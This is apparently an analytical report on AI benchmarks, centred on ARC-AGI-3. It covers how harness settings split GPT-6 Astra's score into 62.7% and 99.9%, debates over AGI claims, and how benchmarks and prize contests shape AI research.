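Scores from before and after the change are also hard to compare because ARC Prize published new versions of 15 of the public games the same day, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). *Workspace Optimization* finds that the total of the baselines for these games rose by 11%, with increases of more than 2% in 11 games and decreases in two. An AI's score on the public games could therefore change in mid-April even if it played exactly as before.

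In the post about the human data, ARC Prize described the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", which is accurate, instead of repeating its earlier claim that humans score 100%. It added, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." But recordings of people playing the games show only that humans can solve them. The claim that we do not yet have AGI also depends on the models' failures and on Chollet's view that a general intelligence would not fail in this way.

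ARC Prize kept the squared efficiency, so early progress raises the score much less than later progress. An agent that completes every level with five times the baseline number of actions scores 4%, and improving to four times the baseline adds only about two points. Improving from twice the baseline to the baseline raises the score from 25% to 100%. A model could therefore improve a great deal while its score stayed close to zero, and a later improvement of similar size could look like a sudden breakthrough.

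## ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model and the claim of an AGI era

The best model in ARC-AGI-3's launch results scored 0.5%. Within six months of the launch, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. But the two models used different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, so anyone citing Astra as evidence about AGI had to choose between its two scores.

### Testing models without a harness

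ARC Prize announced in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. It wanted the leaderboard to help the public judge how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, and a harness can contain a lot of its programmer's intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. It thinks a fair test should treat a model like a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing, practice or tools.

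ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on all 25 games, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that a harness's success on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

The example supports that conclusion only weakly, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The harness worked almost perfectly on one unseen game and not at all on the other. The result does show that harnesses are unreliable. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could play tr87 well with the right support, so its 0% without a harness was a poor measure of its ability.

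"No harness" was also not quite accurate, since a model can't play without software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize used a very simple harness. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but not what would happen to older turns.

ARC Prize did allow any tools that a company ran behind its API (the interface developers use to send requests to a model), because outsiders can't see them. It expected companies to eventually move the best harness ideas behind their APIs. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps, had begun as outside research and become part of OpenAI's o1. Under this policy, a technique could count as an unfair aid when an outside researcher adds it but as part of the model once the company builds it in.

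### ARC Prize's study of failed runs

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and analyzed 160 recordings to explain the scores. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models identified an action's effect but not its purpose in the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container the right way and dip it to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. The models also mistook games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong theory. Completing an easy level sometimes reinforced a mistake. Opus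 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what its clicks did, then got stuck on the second because of that misunderstanding.

ARC Prize blamed the models for all of this. It also found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it, while GPT-5.5 kept proposing theories, including correct ones, without committing to any. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified the relevant mirror effect, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In hindsight, a player might behave this way if it kept forgetting its own reasoning. Forgetting explains Opus's behavior less well, because Opus held on to its mistakes.

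### Two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, the highest official score at the time. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this "scandalous" for a model from a generation that could refute an Erdős conjecture. OpenAI was puzzled because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize's study prompted OpenAI to examine some of Sol's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's poor performance to the official harness.

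After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 screens. In one game that ARC Prize studied in May, Opus 4.7 discovered an important rule on move 227. If the same limit applied then, the harness had already deleted roughly the first 180 moves, along with any notes that Opus hadn't copied into later replies.

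OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings used in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels.

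OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, and the ranking in *Tycho* had suggested about 40%. With its memory intact, Sol was therefore not far behind a typical person.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set the 38.3% beside the 30.2% of Claude Opus 5, which had just quadrupled the official record. That comparison is unfair to Opus 5, whose score comes from the harder semi-private games. If OpenAI's settings had multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor, it would have been

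7.8 × 38.3 / 13.3 ≈ 22%

OpenAI had good evidence that the official score understated what Sol could do, but not that Sol was better than Opus 5.

Chollet responded, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that a harness is off limits if it was made to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He considered general-purpose API settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He accepted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but didn't mind as long as the settings and costs were clear. The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

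Retained reasoning and compaction easily pass Chollet's test because OpenAI already used them in its products. He meant to exclude harnesses like Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games. That score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. Even so, Sol had now scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games without any change to its parameters.

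The rule depends on why someone built a feature, which outsiders often can't check. A company could develop a memory feature because it helps with ARC-AGI-3, then offer it to everyone. Schema's method, writing down a theory and testing it against the evidence, would also be useful far beyond these games. If a company built that method into its API for all customers, the rule might no longer exclude it.

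### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. The Standard harness carries forward only what the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs on the 55 semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
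|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, plausibly because a model that can't reason privately does so in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. The adapter raised the no-reasoning score by more than 60 points, even though there should have been hardly any private reasoning to retain, so compaction probably caused most of that rise.

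At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline includes only people who finished the level, so Astra was beating people who had done relatively well. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

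Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In other notes it recorded the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise.

Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of experience rather than money, so the higher cost doesn't affect whether Astra learned the games efficiently in his sense.

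ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores for many models, lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column without naming a harness. The GPT-6 score comes from the adapter, while the GPT-5.6 score comes from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 scored 62.7%. A reader who doesn't know this could easily conclude that OpenAI's models had become 13 times better in eight weeks.

That is still an eightfold increase, and the new model accounts for most of the 92-point rise. Changing the model first and then the harness attributes 55 points to the model and 37 to the harness. In the opposite order, using the rough estimate of 22% for Sol with OpenAI's settings, the harness accounts for about 15 points and the model for 77. Even the comparison within the Standard harness may put Sol at a slight disadvantage. By late September, the Standard prompt told models they could include any context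 to carry forward, but the prompt in the April paper did not.

EconoTimes noted that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. Buntz (2026), in R&D World, led with the lower score and attributed the higher one to a "custom adapter". The word "custom" is misleading, because OpenAI had not designed the features for these games and any developer could switch them on.

### Which score is the model's own

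ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now reports both scores, but it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

There is a reasonable case for treating 62.7% as Astra's own score. The Standard harness provides everything a player needs to win, and deciding what to write down is part of managing any long task. With the adapter, nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that Astra carries from move to move. A common interface also prevents differences in companies' memory software from looking like differences in their models' intelligence.

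One argument for the 99.9% score is that the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next, although they had no scratch pad. The score compares AI with those people, and the games are meant to test learning over time, so a harness that deletes most of a model's reasoning after each move interferes with the ability being tested. OpenAI also trains its models to use their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's condition for a future AGI is stricter than anything it asked of humans, since nobody has tested how well people would do if they remembered only their own notes between moves.

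*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) helps to show what the Standard harness measures. In one experiment, a small OpenAI model learned a fact early in a task and needed it much later, after the harness had dropped the oldest turns. If the model could look the fact up again, it succeeded every time. If it couldn't, it succeeded in 7.5% of cases, slightly below what guessing would achieve. Inviting the model to take notes, in the same words as the Standard harness, raised this only to 28.5%. The model used the fact whenever its notes still contained it, but they did in only 21.5% of cases, which explains most of its failures.

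ARC-AGI-3 falls between these two conditions. A player who forgets what a key does can usually press it again, but each repeat uses an action and lowers the score. A model with a poor memory therefore looks like an inefficient learner even if it correctly inferred what the key does the first time.

Lencevicius also examined what caused the gap between the two harnesses by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games, where the adapter led by 63 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, while still inviting the model to write notes, closed 86% of the gap without retaining any private reasoning. Summaries without the invitation closed 43%, and adding retained reasoning closed the other 57%. Notes and retained reasoning seem to serve much the same purpose, so a model may need only one of them. The percentages are rough because they come from one model and one counted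 run per game in each set-up, but they are consistent with Astra's large gain with reasoning switched off.

If this holds for other models, ARC Prize could remove most of the gap by summarising old turns in the same way for every company's model. The harness would then be fair between companies and much fairer to AI in the comparison with people. In Lencevicius's tests, dropping old turns cost roughly three to four times as much as keeping the full history, because providers charge less for text they have just processed, and deleting the beginning of a conversation forces them to process the rest again.

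Until such a harness exists, 62.7% is the better figure for ranking Astra against other companies' models. ARC-AGI-3 was built to test whether AI can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, and 99.9% is the more useful figure for that question.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Days earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had dismissed the term AGI. Brockman had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and a term that vague makes his claim hard to disprove.

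ARC-AGI-3 provides little support for the claim under OpenAI's own charter, which defines AGI by paid work. Working out the rules of silent grid games is not paid work, and OpenAI had not reported a GDPval score for Astra. Under the cognitive definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the games test reasoning and working memory but not other abilities, such as hearing or general knowledge. The result matters most under Chollet's definition, because Astra had acquired new skills with less experience than people needed. However, the definition requires this for any skill a human can learn, and Astra had shown it only for 55 games of one type.

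ARC Prize, Chollet's own foundation, called Astra's results a "major milestone" and a "step-function change", but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. When it launched the benchmark, it had also said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

On the narrower question of whether Astra had beaten the benchmark, ARC Prize held to the condition it had set in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* required an AI to match human efficiency, on average, in private games that it sees for the first time. Astra did so on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it "clears this bar".

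The refusal is slightly at odds with ARC Prize's statement in April that its recordings of human play were "the receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. The two positions are consistent if success on the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, as with ARC-AGI-1. But the recordings no longer support the April claim. ARC Prize can still argue that Astra isn't AGI, but only by pointing to what the games leave out, and it doesn't yet have a test that people pass and Astra fails.

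It is also unclear how new the games were to Astra. The official leaderboard is meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, and the technical paper warns that companies could train models on large numbers of imitation games. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI had done this. Such training wouldn't make the scores false, and ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones, so Astra can't simply have memorised solutions. But if Astra had trained on imitation games, its total experience would be far larger than the few moves it made in each game, as with the synthetic puzzles for ARC-AGI-1.

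### December's scores

ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal gives scores from both harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable without naming the harness. This must be the adapter score, because Fable's Standard score is much lower.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
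| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, the benchmark has saturated. The four scores are within 2.5 points of each other, and because ARC Prize caps the credit for each level, a model gains almost nothing by beating people by a wider margin. The Standard scores still span more than 30 points, with Fable ahead of both versions of Astra. They probably depend a good deal on how well each model takes notes, which is useful to know but is not the ability that made ARC-AGI-3 famous.

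Most models score far lower. Of the 19 models from July to November for which ARC Prize lists an ARC-AGI-3 result, six scored above 95% and ten below 11%. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Because the models ran on different harnesses and the scoring rule squares efficiency, the results may exaggerate the split between high and low scorers. But the split also fits ARC Prize's observation that models tend either to grasp a game or to miss the point entirely.

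Open models can do much better with software built for the games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It tests theories with short batches of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that remain available when older text drops out of the model's context. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in those files and its current context. Chollet's rule would keep such a harness off the official leaderboard, but it solves the same memory problem that OpenAI found in July.

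### ARC-AGI-4 and the goalposts

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The organisers accept that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example, but they think AI still falls short at coming up with new ideas.

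The record mostly supports ARC Prize against the possible criticism that it is moving the goalposts by introducing a harder test just after AI beat the last one. ARC Prize had considered invention before Astra passed. *ARC-AGI-3*, published when the best model scored 0.5%, said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach, and gave dependence on human intelligence as a key reason why the models of the time fell short of AGI.

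The complaint would be fairer if the new test abandoned the human standard. For ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two untrained people had solved, so failing them seemed to show that AI lacked something ordinary people have. Ordinary people invent things too, such as a way to carry too many bags or a new rule for a children's game, and a test of that kind of invention would keep that standard. But if ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that only a few exceptional people could produce, a model could fail it and still match almost everyone.

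Scoring will also be difficult. A program can check whether a player has finished a level, but not easily whether an idea is new or only new to the people who wrote the test. The first high score on ARC-AGI-4 will probably start the same argument as Astra's score did, unless ARC Prize decides before the launch which harness counts.

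## How far benchmarks redirect research

ARC Prize wants its benchmarks to influence research as well as measure it. The first goal it lists for its 2026 contest is to get more researchers to explore new ideas, and it describes a "feedback loop" between research questions and advances in AI in its report on Astra.

A benchmark can draw people to a problem, change their methods, change what AI companies train their models to do, or change only the scores that companies publish. Scores can rise in all four cases, so a rising score doesn't show which one happened. Crediting a benchmark with a change in research also requires some idea of what researchers would have done without it.

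### Entrants, prizes and coding tools

The ARC competitions have the clearest record of how many people a benchmark attracts. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the team and paper counts up to 2025, and Faisal gives those for 2026.

| Year | Teams | Papers | Prize money on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 913 | no figure | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 1,430 | 47 | over $1 million |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 90 | $1 million |
| 2026 | 8,466 (two contests) | 708 | $2 million |

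Between 2020 and 2024 the prize money grew at least fiftyfold, but the number of teams rose by only 57%. Much of the new money depended on a team reaching 85%, which nobody did. In 2026 the total prize money doubled and the number of teams rose almost sixfold.

The prizes that didn't depend on reaching a target grew faster than the total, from $125,000 in 2025 to a planned $725,000 in 2026. For 2026, ARC Prize planned $500,000 for the top ARC-AGI-2 scores, including a first prize of $425,000, up from $25,000. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* guaranteed another $150,000, and its *Paper Prize* guaranteed $75,000 for papers, with up to $375,000 more for outstanding ones. The almost sixfold rise in guaranteed money closely matches the growth in the number of teams. The match is probably a coincidence, but the money is a plausible reason for part of that growth.

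The second contest also inflates the count, because a team that entered both may be counted twice, as Tufa Labs probably was. Even if every team had entered both, there would have been 4,233 teams, nearly three times as many as in 2025.

Entering was also easy. When ARC Prize announced the winners of a prize round that had closed on 30 June, it told newcomers that the fastest way to enter was to copy a template or an existing submission. Two of the three winning entries were built on the official template. Many of the 8,466 teams may have made few changes to what they copied.

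AI coding tools probably helped too, since they let people with less experience build a working entry. Case and Danger, for example, credit Claude with help on code and research. Entries per team rose only slightly, from 10.4 in 2025 to 11.6 in 2026, so most of the growth came from new teams. Without a survey of entrants, nobody can say how many came for the money, how many because the tools made it feasible, and how many because AI was failing at something people find easy.

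Some entrants had other motives. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde considers learning from few examples to be the most important problem in AI and chose ARC as a cheap way to work on it. ARC gave Vakde a way to pursue an existing interest rather than redirecting Vakde from other work.

### Where a method can be traced to a benchmark

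The best candidates for research redirected by a benchmark are methods that would make little sense without the benchmark's restrictions. ARC supplies only a few examples per puzzle, and its contests limit computing power. One result is CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, which took third place in the 2025 paper awards. According to Chollet and colleagues, it has 76,000 parameters and is not trained before it is given a puzzle. It starts from random values, searches for the shortest description of that one puzzle, and takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. AI companies were training models with billions of parameters on as much data as they could get, so it is hard to see what else would have led researchers to try this.

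ARC Prize also says that ARC "catalyzed" several refinement methods. That is fair for the versions written for its puzzles, but it is less clear whether the methods affected research elsewhere. According to The Decoder, one observer objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC, and the company replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use. In a more concrete example of transfer, Case and Danger adapted their symbolic puzzle solver to recover differential equations from sparse, noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business.

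By 2026, ARC competitors were borrowing heavily from work on coding agents. Frieder's entry runs on the same software as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Tufa Labs' system, which won the June prize, treats each game as a programming problem. The team found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images of the game. The third-placed entry had its best run with all of its extra components switched off. Much of the rise in ARC scores that year therefore came from research that companies were doing for other reasons.

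SWE-bench had a more direct influence on coding agents. SWE-agent was designed around its tasks, and researchers later copied the benchmark's format for their training collections. But companies had strong commercial reasons to automate programming, so they would probably have built coding agents without SWE-bench, though perhaps more slowly or with different tools. The Apple puzzles had a smaller but clearer effect, because MAKER and LEAD were attempts to fix the failures Apple had reported.

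FrontierMath and METR's time horizons mostly recorded progress rather than redirecting research. OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath, so the company's interest in mathematics came before the benchmark. Epoch AI then wrote harder problems because models had improved. METR's time-horizon graph changed many people's forecasts, but no important training method is known to have come from it.

### Whether ARC identified the arrival of reasoning models

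*ARC-AGI-3* calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark at the time to "precisely identify the advent of frontier AI fluid reasoning". There is good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 detected a large change. Ordinary language models had done badly on it for years while their scores on other benchmarks rose, and then o3 reached 75.7%.

The claim that only ARC identified the arrival of reasoning models is hard to defend. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, three months before it announced o3. On ARC's semi-private puzzles, o1-preview scored 18%, only four points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1-preview solved 45% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, on a single attempt, while GPT-4o solved 9%. The mathematics results made the change obvious,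 but someone who looked only at ARC that September could easily have missed it. ARC Prize could reply that competition mathematics doesn't test "fluid" reasoning, but if that term means whatever ARC measures, the claim is true by definition.

There is even less reason to think that ARC caused OpenAI to build these models. In 2021, OpenAI's work on GSM8K already used a second model to choose among many solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. Both projects used extra computing power on a problem before settling on an answer, as reasoning models do. If any benchmark steered OpenAI towards reasoning, it was more likely a mathematics test than ARC. Yet OpenAI built even GSM8K to study a weakness it already wanted to fix, so the benchmark was partly a product of the research it encouraged.

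OpenAI included public ARC puzzles in the training data for one version of o3. This is evidence that the company cared about its ARC score in late 2024, but not that ARC was the reason for the o3 project.

### What companies train for

Outsiders rarely know what is in a company's training data, so they infer it from a model's behaviour. The colour code in Gemini's reasoning shows that the model had learned about ARC, but it doesn't show that Google deliberately taught the model about it.

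*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could deliberately train a model for ARC puzzles. The company asks the model to invent and solve similar puzzles, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the cycle. This could produce millions of puzzles, enough that the model would rarely meet a truly unfamiliar one. ARC Prize believes that frontier models got dense practice of this kind on the first two versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally".

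If companies deliberately made ARC puzzles to train on, the benchmark redirected some of their training towards a task with no commercial value, but it didn't redirect any if the puzzles were simply part of the public text they collected.

Companies' training of models on programming is well documented, but its cause is unclear. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will first automate work where a computer can check the results and the investment pays off. Programming meets both conditions, so companies would have trained on it even if SWE-bench had never existed. The benchmark's specific contribution was a convenient format for the training tasks.

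A low score can also lead a company to change how its model is run. After GPT-5.6 Sol's result on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI examined the test's harness in July 2026 and turned on two existing settings, which tripled the public score without new training.

### Effort that goes into the score

In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores in their model documentation. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that ARC had become an industry standard. This shows that the companies thought the scores were worth publishing, but they could have published them without changing any of their research.

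*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies put effort into the published score itself on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best result from many versions of a model raises the score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models are each scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tests only one version doesn't get this advantage.

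Singh and colleagues also found that access to the site's data was very uneven. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third. In one experiment, training on this data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions. A company can therefore raise its score through luck and selection, or by training its model to suit the site's visitors. This training changes the model but doesn't necessarily improve its answers to other questions.

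Small gains on academic benchmarks have a similar problem. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of test set can decide which method looks best, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. Pursuing such a gain can therefore redirect months of research without necessarily improving anything.

### Concentration on a few datasets

The widest evidence on what researchers choose to test comes from studies of their papers. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets across 133 research areas, such as facial recognition. Its data came from Papers With Code, a site that linked machine learning papers to their datasets.

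The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly researchers in an area use datasets. It is 0 if they use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area with five datasets would have that coefficient if the datasets accounted for 60%, 15%, 15%, 5% and 5% of uses.

After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, moving from shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% to the shares above would raise it by 0.10. This is a noticeable increase in concentration, but it does not mean that research converged on a single test. The increase was smaller in language research.

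Some concentration on the same datasets is useful, because researchers can't compare methods tested on different data. A more worrying finding is that in most areas, most papers used datasets created for a different task. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was made for recognising objects, but researchers also use it to test image generation. A dataset's popularity can determine what researchers measure, even if another test would suit their problem better.

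Newer evidence from a smaller field supports the same conclusion. *LAND* (2026) examined ten years of datasets in neuromorphic computing, which designs chips and algorithms modelled on nervous systems. The median paper cites only one dataset, even though papers in the field collectively cite about 14 for every new one released. Researchers don't always use the datasets they cite, so the number used may be even lower.

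These figures don't show what researchers would have studied without the benchmarks. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, address that question more directly by tracing the field's history through interviews and computational analysis. They argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" built around ever larger deep learning models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises part of their case, which is that several established methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, since a bigger model reliably gets a better score. If researchers need a record score to publish in a leading venue, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

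Benchmarks plausibly drew researchers away from older methods, but those methods may also have faded because deep learning worked better in practice. Benchmarks can also keep researchers working on unfashionable methods. Deep learning did so badly on ARC-AGI-1 that program search dominated the competition until 2023, and Case and Danger still entered a system without a neural network in 2026. When they combined it with NVARC, the winning neural system from 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that the two approaches solve partly different puzzles.

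### Faster agreement and neglected work

Deep learning is also the main example for people who think shared benchmarks speed up progress. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) places the shift to deep learning in December 2012, when researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network with a record result on ImageNet. In 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference on the approach.

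Many researchers looked down on neural networks before the ImageNet results. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds, and that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years. If he is right, ImageNet redirected the field towards an existing method by producing a result that sceptics could not easily dismiss.

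Koch and colleagues give two reasons why benchmarks can redirect research quickly. A rich institution pays to build a dataset that everyone else can then use, and researchers agree on which method is ahead without waiting for peer review or a theory that explains it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put their test data online for anyone to use repeatedly, against the advice of statisticians, and the practice still worked.

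Funding makes it harder to isolate the effect of the benchmarks themselves. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had the authority and money to make shared tests the norm. Shared tests then helped move AI from hand-written symbolic rules towards machine learning. Researchers who depended on DARPA's grants had good reason to work on its tests, whatever they thought of them, much as ARC's entrants now have a financial reason to work on its puzzles.

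Critics usually reply that quick agreement on one number crowds out work that is hard to score. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts benchmarking with peer review and citation, through which scientists reach agreement slowly while weighing several values. Iranmanesh and co-authors (2026) ask what is lost when evaluation concentrates on benchmarking, though they don't consider it a mistake. In programming, one answer is code quality. SWE-bench rewarded fixes that passed tests, but maintainers working with METR later rejected about half of those fixes. Developers had always cared about readable code, but prominent coding benchmarks didn't include quality in their scores until 2026.

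ARC Prize tries to reward some of what a leaderboard omits. It marks papers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty, with equal weight for each, and says that the accompanying entry need not score highly. But a paper needs more than 4.5 to qualify for the $375,000 pool. If that figure is the average of the six marks, a paper with 2 for accuracy and full marks for everything else gets

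(2 + 5 × 5) / 6 = 4.5

and just misses out. An original idea can earn a share of the pool with a modest score on the puzzles, but not with a very low one.

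## Which design choices the disputes turn on

Most of the disputes in these cases stem from a choice the designers made before any model took the test: which tasks to include, which people to compare AI with, how to score partial success, which harness to allow, who could see the questions, or what to call the benchmark. More data or disclosure settled some disputes, but others would continue even if everyone had full data, because people define AGI differently.

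The clearest example of how task selection affects scores is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an academic test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). One is about the tendons supported by a particular bone in a hummingbird, and another is about syllables in Biblical Hebrew (University of Sydney, 2026).

| Benchmark | How designers chose tasks | Human baseline | Credit for partial success | Harness | Who had seen the questions |
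|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | New puzzles, mostly handmade | Average person 60% and 66%; groups solved nearly all | None | Any in the contests, within computing limits | Hidden tests, but many similar public puzzles |
| SWE-bench | Real fixes that came with tests | None | None | Chosen by each tester | Anyone; the fixes were public |
| FrontierMath | Hard problems with checkable answers | Experts' opinions at launch | None | OpenAI's and Epoch AI's differed | OpenAI had most of them |
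| METR's time horizons | Mostly software tasks that a program can score | Professionals who succeeded | None within a task | METR's own | Little disputed |
| Apple's puzzles | Four known puzzles at growing sizes | None | None | No tools, 64,000 tokens | Solution methods were public |
| GDPval | Professionals' own work | One professional per task | Wins and ties | Detailed prompts and files | Little disputed |
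| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | The freelancer | None | Later versions added time and software | Little disputed |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten abilities from psychology | A well-educated adult | Points for each ability | Unclear whether a model's notes count | No fixed questions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games that at least two people finished | Second-best player, later the median finisher | Squared efficiency on each level | Two, with separate scores | Hidden games, but companies could build imitations |
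| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions that leading models failed | None | None | Little disputed | Public, plus a private held-out set |

### Questions kept because models failed them

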